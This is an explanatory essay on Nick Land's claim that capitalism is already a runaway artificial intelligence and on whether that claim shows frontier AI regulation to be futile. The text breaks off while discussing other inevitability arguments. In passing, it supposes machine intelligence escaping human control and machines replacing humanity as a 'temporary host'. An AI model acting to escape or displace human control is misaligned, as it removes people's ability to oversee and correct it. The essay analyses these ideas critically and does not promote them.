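# Nick Land's claim that capitalism is already a runaway artificial intelligence, and whether it shows that regulating frontier AI cannot work

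## Nick Land, accelerationism and the regulation of frontier AI: background

Nick Land (born 1962) is an English philosopher who has argued since the early 1990s that capitalism and artificial intelligence are a single self-reinforcing process, which people carry out but do not control. He is the best-known theorist of accelerationism, the view that the joint growth of markets and technology should be sped up, or will speed up whatever anyone does. Some readers conclude that if people do not control this process, government attempts to regulate the most capable AI systems are futile.

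The conclusion that regulating frontier AI cannot work can mean that regulation is futile or only that it is hard, and the two are easy to confuse. Regulation is futile if no feasible rule would change the outcome that matters. It is hard if some feasible rule could change that outcome but would be very burdensome or unlikely to succeed. Even a long list of difficulties does not show that regulation is futile. Governments manage to collect taxes, for example, although doing so is hard.

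### Land's career and politics

Land took a doctorate at the University of Essex in 1987, with a thesis on Heidegger, and taught continental philosophy at the University of Warwick until he resigned in 1998. In 1995 he and a colleague, Sadie Plant, founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a collective that mixed French philosophy with science fiction and the occult. The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* lists its other obsessions, including *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator*, H. P. Lovecraft and drum-and-bass. Much of Land's best-known writing comes from these years and shows these influences, which is one reason people still disagree about what he was claiming.

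Land then used amphetamines heavily and had a breakdown. He eventually resurfaced in Shanghai. He admired China's mixture of communism and capitalism, which he has called "the greatest political engine of social and economic development". In the 2010s he wrote a blog, Xenosystems, and became a leading figure in neoreaction, an online movement that rejects democracy and equality. e-flux's *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* names two main representatives of the movement, Land and the American programmer Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* calls Yarvin the nearest thing neoreaction has to a founder. Yarvin wants to replace elected government with a chief executive who has the powers of a monarch. Land wrote admiringly of him in *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), which gave the movement its other name.

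Land still holds his political views and states them openly. In February 2026 he told an audience in San Francisco that Yarvin's model of government, a sovereign corporation with shareholders, was still "completely unsurpassed", and that he would love to see the world broken up into a patchwork of microstates. VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* is a first-hand account of that evening. Land also calls neoreaction social Darwinist, without meaning it as an insult. In a blog post titled "Hell-Baked" he defined social Darwinism as the proposition that "Darwinian processes have no limits relative to us".

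Land also holds what he calls "race realism", the belief that ethnic groups differ in their average traits. The New World reports that he rejects the post-war ethical order outright on that basis. He has predicted a "hyper-racism" in which an intelligent elite pulls ahead of what he calls "genetic refuse". Spike Art Magazine accuses him of "rampant antisemitism". The New Centre for Research & Practice, an online school where he taught, cut ties with him in 2017 over his tweets about Muslims and immigrants. On his blog he argued against white nationalists, whose populism he disliked, but he kept his race realism.

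The liberalism Land likes seems to be the old English kind, with its trade, common law and distant government, which he calls "paleo-liberalism". That would explain how he could criticise modern liberalism and still call himself alarmed about immigration "because I like liberalism", as Sobchak quotes him in the October 2025 interview *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*. The same month, he agreed with a Russian nationalist that modern liberalism is a "moralistic monster".

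None of this settles whether Land is right about capital. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* traces his thesis to "Machinic Desire", a 1993 essay written well over a decade before he joined neoreaction. It finds that in the 2010s he still wanted, as he had in the 1990s, to free runaway capitalism from the "human security system" that held it back. He drew the ideas behind the thesis largely from the left, from Marx and from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. Whether he is right about how investment and technology feed each other does not depend on his views on elections or race, so a reader who rejects those views still has to answer the claim.

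Land's politics do affect his argument at one point, though. By the 2010s he had come to blame the obstruction of capitalism almost entirely on "the Cathedral", Yarvin's word for the universities, media and bureaucracies that neoreactionaries see as one progressive bloc. Someone who wants regulation to fail will find it easy to believe that it must. So the claim that democratic governments cannot act, whether it comes from Land or his readers, needs evidence beyond his theory of capital.

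Land's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 1995 he told *The Guardian* that "a really big upheaval" was coming in 1996. He and his colleagues then placed similar hopes in the millennium bug, but the dotcom crash and Facebook followed instead. But in 1994 he preferred neural networks, which learn from data, to AI that programmers specify from the top down, and he was right about that well before most people. He told *Compact* that Donald Trump's return to office had put him in "back to the drawing board mode" and that he could claim no "prophetic vindication" from it.

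### Why people are reading him again

Much of the recent attention to Land traces back to *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) credited him with the phrase "techno-capital machine" and included him in a closing list of "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism". Journalists have repeated the "patron saint" title ever since. It is weaker evidence of Land's influence than its fame suggests, because the list has 56 entries, including Andy Warhol and John Galt, a character in a novel. Still, Andreessen advises the White House, and people at his firm, a16z, have since discussed Land on the firm's show, which billed him as "Silicon Valley's favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher".

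Two broadcasts in October 2025 brought Land a much wider audience. On Tucker Carlson's programme, the podcaster Conrad Flynn described him as "huge in Silicon Valley" and as the thinker behind an effort to summon demons with AI. Land also debated Aleksandr Dugin, the Russian nationalist philosopher sometimes called "Putin's brain". Their conversation was largely about theology and English history, but when it touched on AI, Land said that Carlson's alarm about the technology was close to heresy because it assumed that God's plan for the world could go off course. Land was using new vocabulary for his older idea that nobody can divert the process.

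Articles followed in the *Financial Times*, *Tablet*, and elsewhere. In February 2026, VICE attended a party in Land's honour at a San Francisco mansion said to belong to the founder of the AI image company Midjourney. The musician Grimes was there, and Yarvin, a surprise guest, met Land for the first time. Academics are reading Land too. Legal Theory Blog's *Rawlinson on Nick Land’s Transcendental-Materialist Jurisprudence* (2026), posted on December 4, announces a paper on Land's philosophy of law by Harry Rawlinson, of the law schools at Bristol and Exeter.

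It is unclear how much Land's ideas influence what AI companies do. When Compact asked him, he said he had "no idea" and was not in regular contact with anyone in the industry. The sources show that some rich and well-connected people enjoy reading him, but not that any AI company made a different decision because of him.

### Feedback, and the several things called accelerationism

Land's argument rests on the idea of feedback, which comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In negative feedback, a departure from a set state triggers a correction in the opposite direction. The standard example is a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room cools below the set temperature and off when the room warms up.

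In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change. When a microphone is too near its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint noise, which the amplifier makes louder and the loudspeaker sends back to the microphone. The cycle repeats until the noise becomes a howl. If each trip round the loop multiplies the signal by a factor *g*, a disturbance of size *x* becomes *x* × *g*ⁿ after *n* trips. With the loudspeaker 3.4 metres away, sound makes about a hundred trips a second, so even if *g* is only 1.1, the noise grows about 14,000-fold in the first second.

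But if *g* is 0.9, the same noise dies away. A steady sound fed into that loop grows to ten times its original strength (the multiple is 1/(1 − *g*)) and stays there. This is still positive feedback, but it doesn't run away. Even when *g* exceeds one, the howl stops growing once the amplifier reaches its maximum output, or sooner if somebody turns the volume down. So we can't tell from the presence of positive feedback alone whether a process's gain exceeds one or whether anyone can reduce it.

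In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land assumes that modern history is a runaway circuit in which commerce and industry excite each other without limit, and "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master". He contrasts this with negative feedback, which holds a system in place. His examples are the thermostat and the governor that keeps a steam engine at constant speed. He calls the opposite of negative feedback deterritorialization, a word he takes from Deleuze and Guattari for a process breaking free of the customs, places and institutions that held it.

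Accelerationism takes its slogan, "accelerate the process", from Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* (1972). Benjamin Noys, a hostile critic, gave the movement its name about forty years later, and people now use the name for at least five different things.

Land's accelerationism is mainly descriptive. It holds that capital accelerates, that it has no purpose beyond its own growth, and that the only way forward is further into capitalism. Left accelerationism, which Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams set out in a 2013 manifesto, aims to keep the technological dynamism and get rid of capitalism. Land thinks this is impossible because, in his view, anything that reliably drives acceleration is capital. Unconditional accelerationism, developed by a younger group he praises, drops both political programmes and holds that no one can steer the process.

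Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the Silicon Valley strain. Its supporters believe that faster technological growth, especially in AI, is good for people and that they should promote it. Andreessen does not use the name, but two of e/acc's founders appear under their online handles at the top of his list of saints, and he defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Land sees humanity as a temporary host, whereas Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine "works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. Land told Sobchak that the acceleration "isn't progress". Some who write about Land's ideas think little of e/acc; zisefirstlight, in *NRx with Cathedral Characteristics*, dismisses it as no longer subversive.

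The last use is the most common in crime reporting. Violent extremists, most visibly on the far right, call themselves accelerationists because they hope that attacks will hasten the collapse of the existing order. They share with Land the word and the idea that things must get worse faster, but terrorism has no role in his argument about capital, because he thinks the process needs no such help.

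From here on, accelerationism means Land's version unless another is named. Its difference from e/acc matters for regulation. Someone who says that AI *should* go faster has given no reason to think that rules would fail to slow it, and may well worry that they would succeed. Only the claim that the process *cannot* be steered bears on whether regulation is futile.

### Frontier AI and what it would mean to regulate it

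An optimiser is a process that searches among possibilities and keeps those that score higher on some measure. Natural selection is one example, and training a neural network is another. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, the model's parameters, in whatever direction reduces the error. The definition does not require a mind or an intention, so it makes sense to ask whether a market is also an optimiser.

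Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes over time, so lawmakers who want to regulate them need a test that can change too. One candidate is compute, the computing power a developer uses to train or run a model. Engineers can express the compute used in a training run as a total number of arithmetic operations. Unlike ideas and software, compute has a physical side, because it comes from specialised chips that sit in large buildings and use a great deal of electricity.

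Regulation covers measures that have little in common. Disclosure rules require a developer to publish information such as its safety plans, or to report accidents to an agency. Testing requirements make the developer or an outside body check a model for dangerous abilities, usually before release. Licensing is stricter, since nobody may train or sell a model of a certain kind without permission. Liability leaves a company free to act but lets those it harms sue. Governments can also restrict who may buy advanced chips, or how many. The strictest measure is a pause, which temporarily bans training models above a given level.

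An argument against one of these measures may not apply to the others. If a country pauses alone, its rivals may carry on, but a country that makes its own AI companies report accidents will learn something from the reports even if no other country does the same. Whether better reporting would change any outcome that matters is a further question. Regulation is futile only if every feasible rule fails, so anyone who claims it is futile has to address the whole range of measures, including combinations, and not just the most ambitious one.

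## What Land means when he says capitalism is artificial intelligence

Land told a conference in March 2014 that "there's only really been one question" behind his previous twenty years of work. That question gave the talk its title, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (2014). A teleological account explains a thing by the end it moves towards, so on its face the title means that capitalism and AI are moving towards the same end. This is a narrower claim than "capitalism is AI", which Land has also claimed, and readers often confuse the two.

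Land makes the argument behind both versions across three decades of essays, talks and interviews, some closer to science fiction than philosophy, so a reader has to piece it together.

### How AI got into the argument

Land starts from a passage in *Anti-Oedipus* in which Deleuze and Guattari ask which path is the revolutionary one. The economist Samir Amin was advising poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari suggest going further into it instead, because the market may not yet have dissolved enough of the old order. That is the context of "accelerate the process", a phrase they credit to Nietzsche. In his 2017 introduction to accelerationism, Land quotes the passage next to an 1848 speech in which Marx supported free trade because it was destructive and would hasten the revolution. Land keeps the advice to accelerate but not Marx's expectation that something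 else would follow capitalism. For Land, destroying capitalism and intensifying it are the same thing.

This is a selective use of Deleuze and Guattari, who also thought that capitalism rebuilds much of what it dissolves. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Vincent Lê reminded Land of their remark that "everything returns or recurs: states, nations, families". Land answered that the two had "absolutely zero authority" for him. A theory of capital isn't wrong because it departs from its source, but the rebuilding that Land leaves out still matters. In *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, a Lithuanian study of Land's idea of capital, Linartas Tuomas (2022) objects that capitalism's growth also brings hard borders and revived traditionalism, and that Land underrates this negative feedback. Land needs to show that capitalism dissolves faster than it rebuilds, and he can't rely on *Anti-Oedipus*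 for that.

He added AI in the early 1990s. In "Machinic Desire" (1993), later reprinted in his collected writings, *Fanged Noumena*, he says that "we are being drawn out to it". He thinks the economy is already moving towards AI, and denies that it will simply turn up one day in a software laboratory. He calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of the productive machinery, meaning that they do its thinking from inside. On this view, trying to free the economy by removing its markets would be like trying to free a worker's mind by removing the cortex.

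The same essay borrows a model from biology. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals, and that carbon molecules formed on the crystals and gradually took over the copying until they no longer needed the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that machines might be doing the same to us. This makes Land's remark that mankind is a "temporary host" less mystical, because machines could replace us without defeating us, once they no longer needed us. But Cairns-Smith's idea is a conjecture about the origin of life, and Land uses it as an analogy. It illustrates the sort of takeover he has in mind but isn't evidence that one has begun.

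A year later, Land's *Meltdown* gave the process a history that starts in the Renaissance, when new habits of calculation combined with ocean trade. Markets then "learn to manufacture intelligence", while politics "tries to get a grip". Land writes that to capital, man is "a problem, drag". The prose is lurid, but the economic mechanism it describes is fairly ordinary. Wages are a cost, so firms buy machines to do what they would otherwise pay people to do, and they break the remaining work into pieces that machines can do next.

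"Meltdown" also lists the years in which the process passes a threshold: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Land leaves readers to work out that the gaps halve each time, from 256 years to 128, 64, 32 and so on. Since 256 + 128 + 64 + … adds up to 512, an endless series of thresholds would converge on 2012, and a quantity that doubled at each one would become infinite in that year.

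That claim is much stronger than exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays the same and the quantity is finite on every date. 2012 passed without the result Land predicted, and Tuomas says flatly that Land was wrong about the date. A missed date doesn't refute the mechanism, but the neat powers of two suggest that Land chose the curve for its shape rather than deriving it from anything about markets.

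### Nets, mills and looms

Land gave a more orderly account twenty years later in "Teleoplexy", an essay for Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian's anthology *#ACCELERATE#*. "Teleoplexy" opens with the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea of "roundaboutness", which is that people can often produce more if they first spend time and resources on better tools than if they start making what they want right away.

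Suppose a woman catches five fish a day by hand. She spends ten days making a net instead of fishing, so she forgoes fifty fish, and afterwards she catches fifteen a day. The larger catch makes up for that loss in five days, but she needs saved fish to eat while she makes the net. Her investment requires both saving, which is economic, and making the net, which is technical. Land concludes that once this kind of investment takes off across a society, technology and economics are barely distinct. He combines the two words as "techonomic".

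Nothing so far makes her build a second net. If fifteen fish are plenty, she can stop. For the process to continue, something has to penalise stopping, and in Lê's version of the argument, which Land largely accepts, competition does this. A rival with better nets can sell fish more cheaply, so a fisher who spends all her profits on comfort eventually loses her customers to one who bought equipment. Competition also sorts the equipment. Many people try many different tools, and lower costs and higher profits show which were real improvements. (Land takes the idea that prices carry information largely from the economist Friedrich Hayek.)

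The loop between commerce and industry works in a similar way on the scale of a country. A mill that sells cloth to a whole country can afford a steam engine that it couldn't afford by selling to one valley. The engine makes the cloth cheaper, so the mill can sell it to buyers further away, and the extra trade pays for a better engine. Land calls acceleration the normal behaviour of such a circuit.

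The loop may level off once buyers have enough cloth, though, just as the loudspeaker's howl levels off. In "Teleoplexy" Land divides feedback processes into explosions and traps and identifies modernity as an explosion, but by his own account this is a hypothesis, because he hasn't measured it. He describes the growing quantity as something like a speed or a temperature, and writes that "Accelerationism has eventually to measure it (or disintegrate trying)". He also warns that the obvious measures, such as how concentrated capital is, may be hard to obtain and may not agree with one another.

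The last step is the reversal of means and ends. Ordinarily, somebody buys a loom because somebody else wants cloth. Under competition, a mill owner buys looms to earn money for more looms, and the cloth is almost incidental. Land's formula is "Means of production become the ends of production". He presents this as the charge that defenders of tradition have always brought against the modern world, that it has already suffered a kind of "robot rebellion" by its own tools. He doesn't deny the charge, but he rejects the idea that anyone ought to undo the reversal. He coined the word teleoplexy for this twisting of purposes, from *telos* (an end or purpose) and a suffix suggesting folds and tangles.

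Land thinks the reversal doesn't require people to have very odd desires, such as wanting looms for their own sake. In "Machinic Desire" he had already called greed an "obsolete psychological category". Someone who has ten billion dollars and is working to double it can't be doing so for anything the money will buy. Land treats such a person as a working part of the expansion of capital. The point behind that description is about who ends up controlling resources, whatever anyone wants, and one can see it without accepting the description.

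### Two firms over fifty years

A small calculation shows how a result like this can come about without anyone choosing it. Two firms start with £1 million each, and both earn 10% a year on their capital. One owner reinvests 90% of the returns and lives on the rest. The other reinvests 30%. Their capital therefore grows at 9% and 3% a year, and after *n* years the first firm's share of the total is

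1.09ⁿ / (1.09ⁿ + 1.03ⁿ).

After fifty years the first firm has about 74 times its starting capital and the second about 4.4 times, so the first holds 94% of their combined capital. If a tax takes half of both firms' returns and the owners still reinvest the same fractions of what is left, the growth rates fall to 4.5% and 1.5%.

| Year | First firm's share, no tax | Total capital, no tax | First firm's share, taxed | Total capital, taxed |
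|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | £2.0m | 50% | £2.0m |
| 10 | 64% | £3.7m | 57% | £2.7m |
| 25 | 80% | £10.7m | 67% | £4.5m |
| 50 | 94% | £78.7m | 81% | £11.1m |

Neither owner set out to put nearly all the capital into a firm that exists mainly to grow. Compounding alone produced that result, though someone who saw only the last row might well say that capital wants to expand. Even with the tax, the first firm's share still rises to 94%, in about year 97.

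This seems to support Land, but the tax has also cut the total capital in year 50 to a seventh of what it would have been. That is a large effect for anyone who worries more about how big the process gets than about which firm owns it. The first firm's share also keeps rising only because the tax treats both firms alike. If the government took two thirds of the returns of whichever firm was larger, and nothing from the smaller one, the first firm would also grow at 3% once it had pulled ahead, and the split would stay close to half and half. The fact that nobody chose the outcome therefore doesn't show that nobody could change it.

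The model also assumes that both firms earn 10% forever, however big they get, though real firms tend to run out of good projects. The owners never change their habits, and they have no heirs who would rather spend the money. No new firm enters and nobody goes bankrupt. The two firms don't compete for customers, so the model illustrates compounding but leaves out the pressure that competition puts on anyone who would like to stop.

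It also leaves out the customers. If every owner lived on a tenth of the profits and paid the staff as little as possible, it is hard to see who would buy the output. Land noticed this problem himself, writing in "Meltdown" that each part of the system encourages people to spend lavishly while the system as a whole depends on them not doing so.

For Land's purposes, the two-firm model's most important omission is technology. As the first firm comes to dominate, the two firms' combined growth rate rises from 6% a year to about 8.7%, but it can never pass 9%. For growth to keep accelerating, the return itself has to rise, as it might if each generation of machines made it easier to invent the next. AI matters so much to Land because a machine that could do the inventing would complete this feedback loop. The model doesn't show whether that will happen or how far it would go.

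Politics is missing too, and Land is less fatalistic about it than his reputation suggests. After hearing Lê set out the reinvestment argument, he said he agreed with a huge amount of it, then asked where it had all gone wrong. He complained that people all over the world treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs, and spend the eggs on other projects instead of reinvesting them. At one time, the political process had seemed to him to be simply destroying capitalism. He would have had no reason to worry about governments if the reinvestment loop ran at full strength whatever they did.

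In the same conversation, Land also suggested that all human societies are mechanisms for fending capitalism off, and that its escape was an anomaly. He borrowed this idea from the anthropologist Pierre Clastres by way of Deleuze and Guattari. In his account, capitalism started in northern Italy because the city-states there couldn't agree on anything, so a military engineer turned away by one city could take his invention to the next. Land calls the arrangements that hold capitalism back "containment". His example implies that containment had usually worked, and that it failed under particular conditions.

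### Metaphor, shared structure or identity

Even someone who accepts the whole mechanism could read the "is" in "capitalism is artificial intelligence" in three ways. It could be a metaphor, meaning that an economy nobody controls is a bit like a machine with a mind of its own. It could mean that the two share a structure, so that the same description fits both. Or it could mean an identity, that the two are one process because they end in the same thing. These readings have very different consequences, and Land's texts support all of them to some extent.

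Land seems to mean literally that capitalism is artificial intelligence. He told the 2014 conference that this was a "fundamental thesis" he found more and more persuasive, and people don't usually talk like that about a figure of speech. His writings of the 1990s are the easiest to take as metaphor. "Machinic Desire" opens with a scene from *Blade Runner*, and "Meltdown" begins "The story goes like this". Spike Art Magazine recommends reading Land in much the same way today, saying that readers need not believe literally in an evil AI from the future to find that his ideas fit the present. That may be the sensible way to enjoy him, but no prediction follows from a metaphor, so it wouldn't help anyone arguing about regulation.

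Most of the 2014 talk supports the reading that capitalism and AI share a structure. Land lists terms used both in economics and in research on intelligent machines, such as spontaneous order, self-organisation and emergence. Each describes many simple parts producing an ordered result that no central planner designed. He says he became interested in the overlap through Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* and research at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems. He was also struck that some people who had worked on building AI had begun to ask what safeguards could protect humanity from it, which looked to him just like the old political debate about how to restrain markets. In the later conversation, he told Lê that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "strongly analogous, if not exactly the same thing". The precise name for this reading would be "structurally isomorphic",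 which is Lê's phrase, though Land did not object to it.

Capitalism does seem to resemble AI in a real way, since profit selects among the technologies that firms try out, much as training selects a model's parameters. But if markets and AI systems both improve through trial and selection, we learn something about how they grow and very little about what would stop either of them. For example, a rabbit population on an island and an unpaid loan can grow by the same equation. The rabbits stop multiplying when the grass runs out, while the loan stops growing when the borrower goes bankrupt, so studying the loan would not show us what limits the rabbits.

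Land stated the identity most plainly in a 2017 video interview, where, Tuomas reports, he said that capitalism and AI are the same phenomenon and the same process. Lê takes him at his word, and argues in *Capitalism as Singularity* that the technological singularity, the point at which machine intelligence escapes human control, has already happened. The rest of Land's writing is mostly more careful. The word "teleological" in the title of his 2014 talk places the identity in the end that capitalism and AI are heading towards, and two things can share an end without being the same. In the talk, he asked his audience whether the two sides were "usefully separated" and whether they were converging, but he didn't answer either question.

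"Teleoplexy" describes where this process would end. The price system would come to value everything by how much it contributed to the system's own growth. It would direct investment into automation, self-replication and self-improvement, until prices, which have always carried information, became part of a thinking machine that improves itself. At his most careful, Land treats this as a prediction that could be false. He asks what it would take for it to happen, and he gives accelerationism the job of tracking the development "whether to confirm or disconfirm" it. He adds that a negative result would supply a proper ecological theory of the Anthropocene, the age in which human activity dominates the planet.

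*Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, an excerpt from a forthcoming book on Land, examines the logic of his claim more closely than he does. It uses Kant's distinction between analytic statements, which are true by definition ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, which tell us something new. Land talks as if his thesis were analytic, but no definition of capitalism mentions AI. The excerpt proposes that the statement is synthetic now but will turn out to have been analytic all along once capitalism has produced a superintelligence. This is ingenious, but if only the outcome can make the statement true, nobody can know it today or use it as a premise about what the outcome must be. A reader's reply to the excerpt seems closer to the evidence. It describes tendencies pushing towards something like AI, whose arrival might change what capitalism is without revealing that it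 was already AI.

In 2017 Land defined capital as "nothing beside the abstract accelerative social factor". If capital means whatever speeds society up, and AI speeds society up, then AI is capital and no fact could show otherwise. But this is a poor way to establish that capitalism is AI, because the claim is then no longer about banks, shareholders and firms, which are what most people mean by capitalism and what laws apply to.

 

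The claim that capitalism and artificial intelligence share a structure has the most evidence behind it. The claim that they are identical would need a further premise, that the feedback loop keeps speeding up until the two are identical, which Land has left for others to measure.

### An invasion from the future

In the most quoted line of "Machinic Desire", Land writes that what people take for the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent ...", which "must assemble itself entirely from its enemy's resources". The second half is easier to understand. Triple Ampersand (2025) reads the line as a description of infiltration, since an organism that can defend itself against attack from outside is weak against something that grows within it. The enemy is humanity, and its resources are our labour, savings and desires. The invader consists of factories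 and computers that people built for their own reasons, so nobody sees an invasion.

The phrase "from the future" is harder to interpret. Read literally, it means backward causation, in which the finished superintelligence causes the history that produces it. Some of Land's phrases invite this reading. In "Circuitries" (1992) he writes that negative feedback makes a loop in time, whereas positive feedback "loops time 'itself'". In "Meltdown" certain signals register "the influence of the future upon its past". Much more recently, he told Lê that "capitalism has already taken the future and is flowing back to us". But he proposes no physical mechanism for this, and history would look the same to us if the literal claim were false.

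In "Teleoplexy" Land points out that an asset's price depends on what people expect it to earn. Suppose investors think an unbuilt factory will be worth £100 million in ten years, and they want a return of 10% a year. They will pay up to about £38.6 million for it today (100 divided by 1.1 ten times over). Land writes that values which don't yet exist, except as estimates of probability and risk, "acquire a power of command" over the economy in this way. The cause is therefore a belief that investors hold now. If the belief is wrong, they still spend the money, and a crash follows.

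Stories, like prices, can influence what people do. Land and the CCRU called a fiction that makes itself real a hyperstition. If enough engineers grow up with stories about thinking machines and decide to build one, the imagined machine has shaped the events that led to the real one, even though every cause came before its effect.

Selection can also make a process look as if its outcome were driving it. Eyes seem designed for seeing, although natural selection involves no plan. Biologists call this appearance of purpose teleonomy, and Land says in "Teleoplexy" that the purposiveness he has in mind includes it. Seen from year 50, the history of the two firms appears to lead to the success of the one that reinvests, but a different tax in year 10 would have changed the outcome.

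A literal invasion from the future would have to succeed, since the invader must exist in order to send it, but an expectation can fail. Land hasn't quite chosen between the two. When Lê asked how politics could slow something inescapable, Land compared the problem to Calvinism, in which God has already settled everything and people still have to act. He said that for the people acting, "the future is undetermined" and the plan might not work. He added that the other side, on which the plan can't fail, is the stronger one, but he gave no argument beyond the comparison with theology.

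## How the claim is turned into a case against regulation

Land's essays on capitalism don't contain a step-by-step argument that regulating frontier AI cannot work, so readers who draw that conclusion have to supply the steps. The futility argument, pieced together from Land and from people who argue in a similar spirit, has five premises:

1. Capitalism is a runaway optimiser, of the same kind that a runaway AI would be (see "Whether a market is an optimiser, and whether it is intelligent").
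2. A process of this kind discards any goals that people impose on it (see "Whether competition overrides any goal an AI is given").
3. Restraints on it have not lasted (see "Whether profitable technologies have been restrained before").
4. When one country or company restrains itself, its rivals undo the effect (see "Whether rivals will undo any restraint").
5. Governments are too slow to act in time, and too dependent on the process to act against it (see "Whether governments can act in time and independently").

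Therefore, no regulation of frontier AI can work.

The claims about history, rivals and governments would support this conclusion even if capitalism were nothing like an AI. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union each built nuclear weapons partly because the other did, even though the Soviet Union had abolished capitalism. Only the claim about discarded goals depends on the first premise, because it is about what a process "of this kind" does.

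So refuting the statement that capitalism is artificial intelligence doesn't show that regulation can work. A poor historical record, competition between countries and slow parliaments would still be reasons to expect regulation to fail often, though not always. If capitalism threw off every goal that people gave it, as Land's theory holds, regulation would always fail. Without Land's first two premises, anyone who argues that regulation is futile, and not just hard, has to show that rivals undo every restraint completely or that governments can never act in time.

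### What it would mean for a rule to fail

Suppose a law requires developers to test, before releasing a new model, whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon. People may object to the law for very different reasons.

| Verdict | What the critic believes about the testing law | What would answer the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Futile | No feasible version would make an attack less likely | One feasible version that would |
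| Hard | Some version would, but at a high cost or with a low chance of success | A cheaper or more reliable version |
| Harmful | The law would have real effects, and on balance bad ones, such as delaying new vaccines | Evidence that the benefits are larger |
| Undesirable | Nobody should hold developers back, even if the law did what it was meant to do at little cost | An argument about values |

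A critic can't consistently claim that a law will leave AI development unchanged and also delay a cure for cancer. They can consistently claim that it will fail to protect people and waste public money, since a useless law can still be expensive.

Regulation can also succeed to different degrees. A company that runs the required tests and files the results has obeyed the law, even if it was already running those tests. The law has changed what developers do if a company adds safeguards or withholds a model because of it. It has lowered the risk only if an attack becomes less likely, which may not happen if would-be attackers can download an equally capable open-weight model from another country.

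The futility argument is about risk. A high rate of compliance doesn't refute it, and a company that finds a loophole doesn't prove it.

### How far Land goes himself

Land comes closest to concluding that regulation cannot work in his 2017 introduction to accelerationism. He argues that people treat the time they have to make decisions as fixed, when it is shrinking. A society needs time to notice a change, argue about it and agree on a response, and the change speeds up in the meantime. "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long," he writes. He expects humanity to decide that the acceleration is a problem and that something must be done, and he replies, "You're finally saying that now? Perhaps we ought to get started?"

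This is the premise that governments act too slowly. Land states it confidently but doesn't compare the time it takes to pass a law with the time it takes to develop a technology. He also wrote the essay before any country had passed a law on frontier AI. The phrase "too late" seems inconsistent with his view that nobody could ever have steered the process, since it suggests that an earlier start might have helped.

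In a later conversation with Land, Lê suggested that if capitalism is a superintelligence in the making, then politics is a "friendly AI project", a phrase he borrowed from researchers who want to build AI that is safe for people. On this view, social democracy and fascism both try to make capitalism serve some other goal, and communism tries to get rid of it. Land replied that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "strongly analogous". This seems to count against regulation, since regulators would be repeating an old political project.

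But Land then told Lê that political power ranks above property. Owners keep what they own because a higher authority permits it, and that authority could change its mind. He said the Chinese Communist Party could "just tear the whole thing down" whenever it liked, and doesn't because its leaders aren't idiots. He thinks China was "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening" for a long time.

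In Land's account, governments could suppress capitalism, but the ruinous consequences stop them. Lenin's government abolished most private property, then brought markets back in 1921 under its New Economic Policy. Land says it did so because people would otherwise have starved and other countries would have taken advantage. His verdict here is therefore that suppression is "harmful", but it applies to abolishing markets altogether, which is a far bigger undertaking than making an AI company test its models.

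Land even described conditions in which restraint would succeed. He expects that if the West collapsed and China dominated the world, the Chinese government would have no competitors to worry about and would contain capitalism again. He calls capitalism "basically the exploitation of the coordination problem", meaning that it escapes restraint because separate powers fail to agree. (His 2015 lectures, discussed under "Whether rivals will undo any restraint", also bear on this.) Land therefore seems to fear that broad coordination would work, which makes him a poor authority for anyone who thinks it couldn't.

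Lê proposed, as a compromise, that politics can't change where capitalism is going but can make it go faster or slower. Land told him he had it "exactly right". This concession leaves room for regulation to work, because a delay could change the outcome that matters. Suppose a dangerous kind of AI will arrive in seven years if nobody interferes, and researchers need ten years to learn how to control it. If a rule delayed the AI by four years without also delaying the research, the destination would be the same in Lê's terms, but people would know how to control the AI when it arrived.

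### Other people who argue from inevitability

The founders of effective accelerationism, including Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, appeal to a law of nature rather than to a theory of capital like Land's. In 2022 they argued that thermodynamics favours systems that capture and use more energy, so intelligence and civilisation tend to grow. Even if they are right, this tendency operates over millions or billions of years, and we can't infer from it whether a parliament could delay a product by eighteen months.

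Andreessen can sound like Land, as when he writes in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that the upward spiral of markets and invention has run for hundreds of years "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". But near the end he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is "open, not predetermined", and in much of the manifesto he complains that restraint works too well. President Nixon called in 1973 for a thousand nuclear power plants by 2000, and the United States didn't build them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should be held back until it is shown to be safe, and he worries that the same thinking will stop nuclear fusion.

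Andreessen likewise believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls the resulting deaths a form of murder. He must therefore think that regulation could slow AI down, since a law with no effect couldn't cause those deaths. His objection is that slowing AI would be harmful. If he is right about nuclear power, people who think AI regulation can work could also cite it as a profitable technology that governments held back for decades.

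The fullest recent case for inevitability comes from Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. Fortune reported that its founders came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, which one of them had co-founded. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which eventually reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

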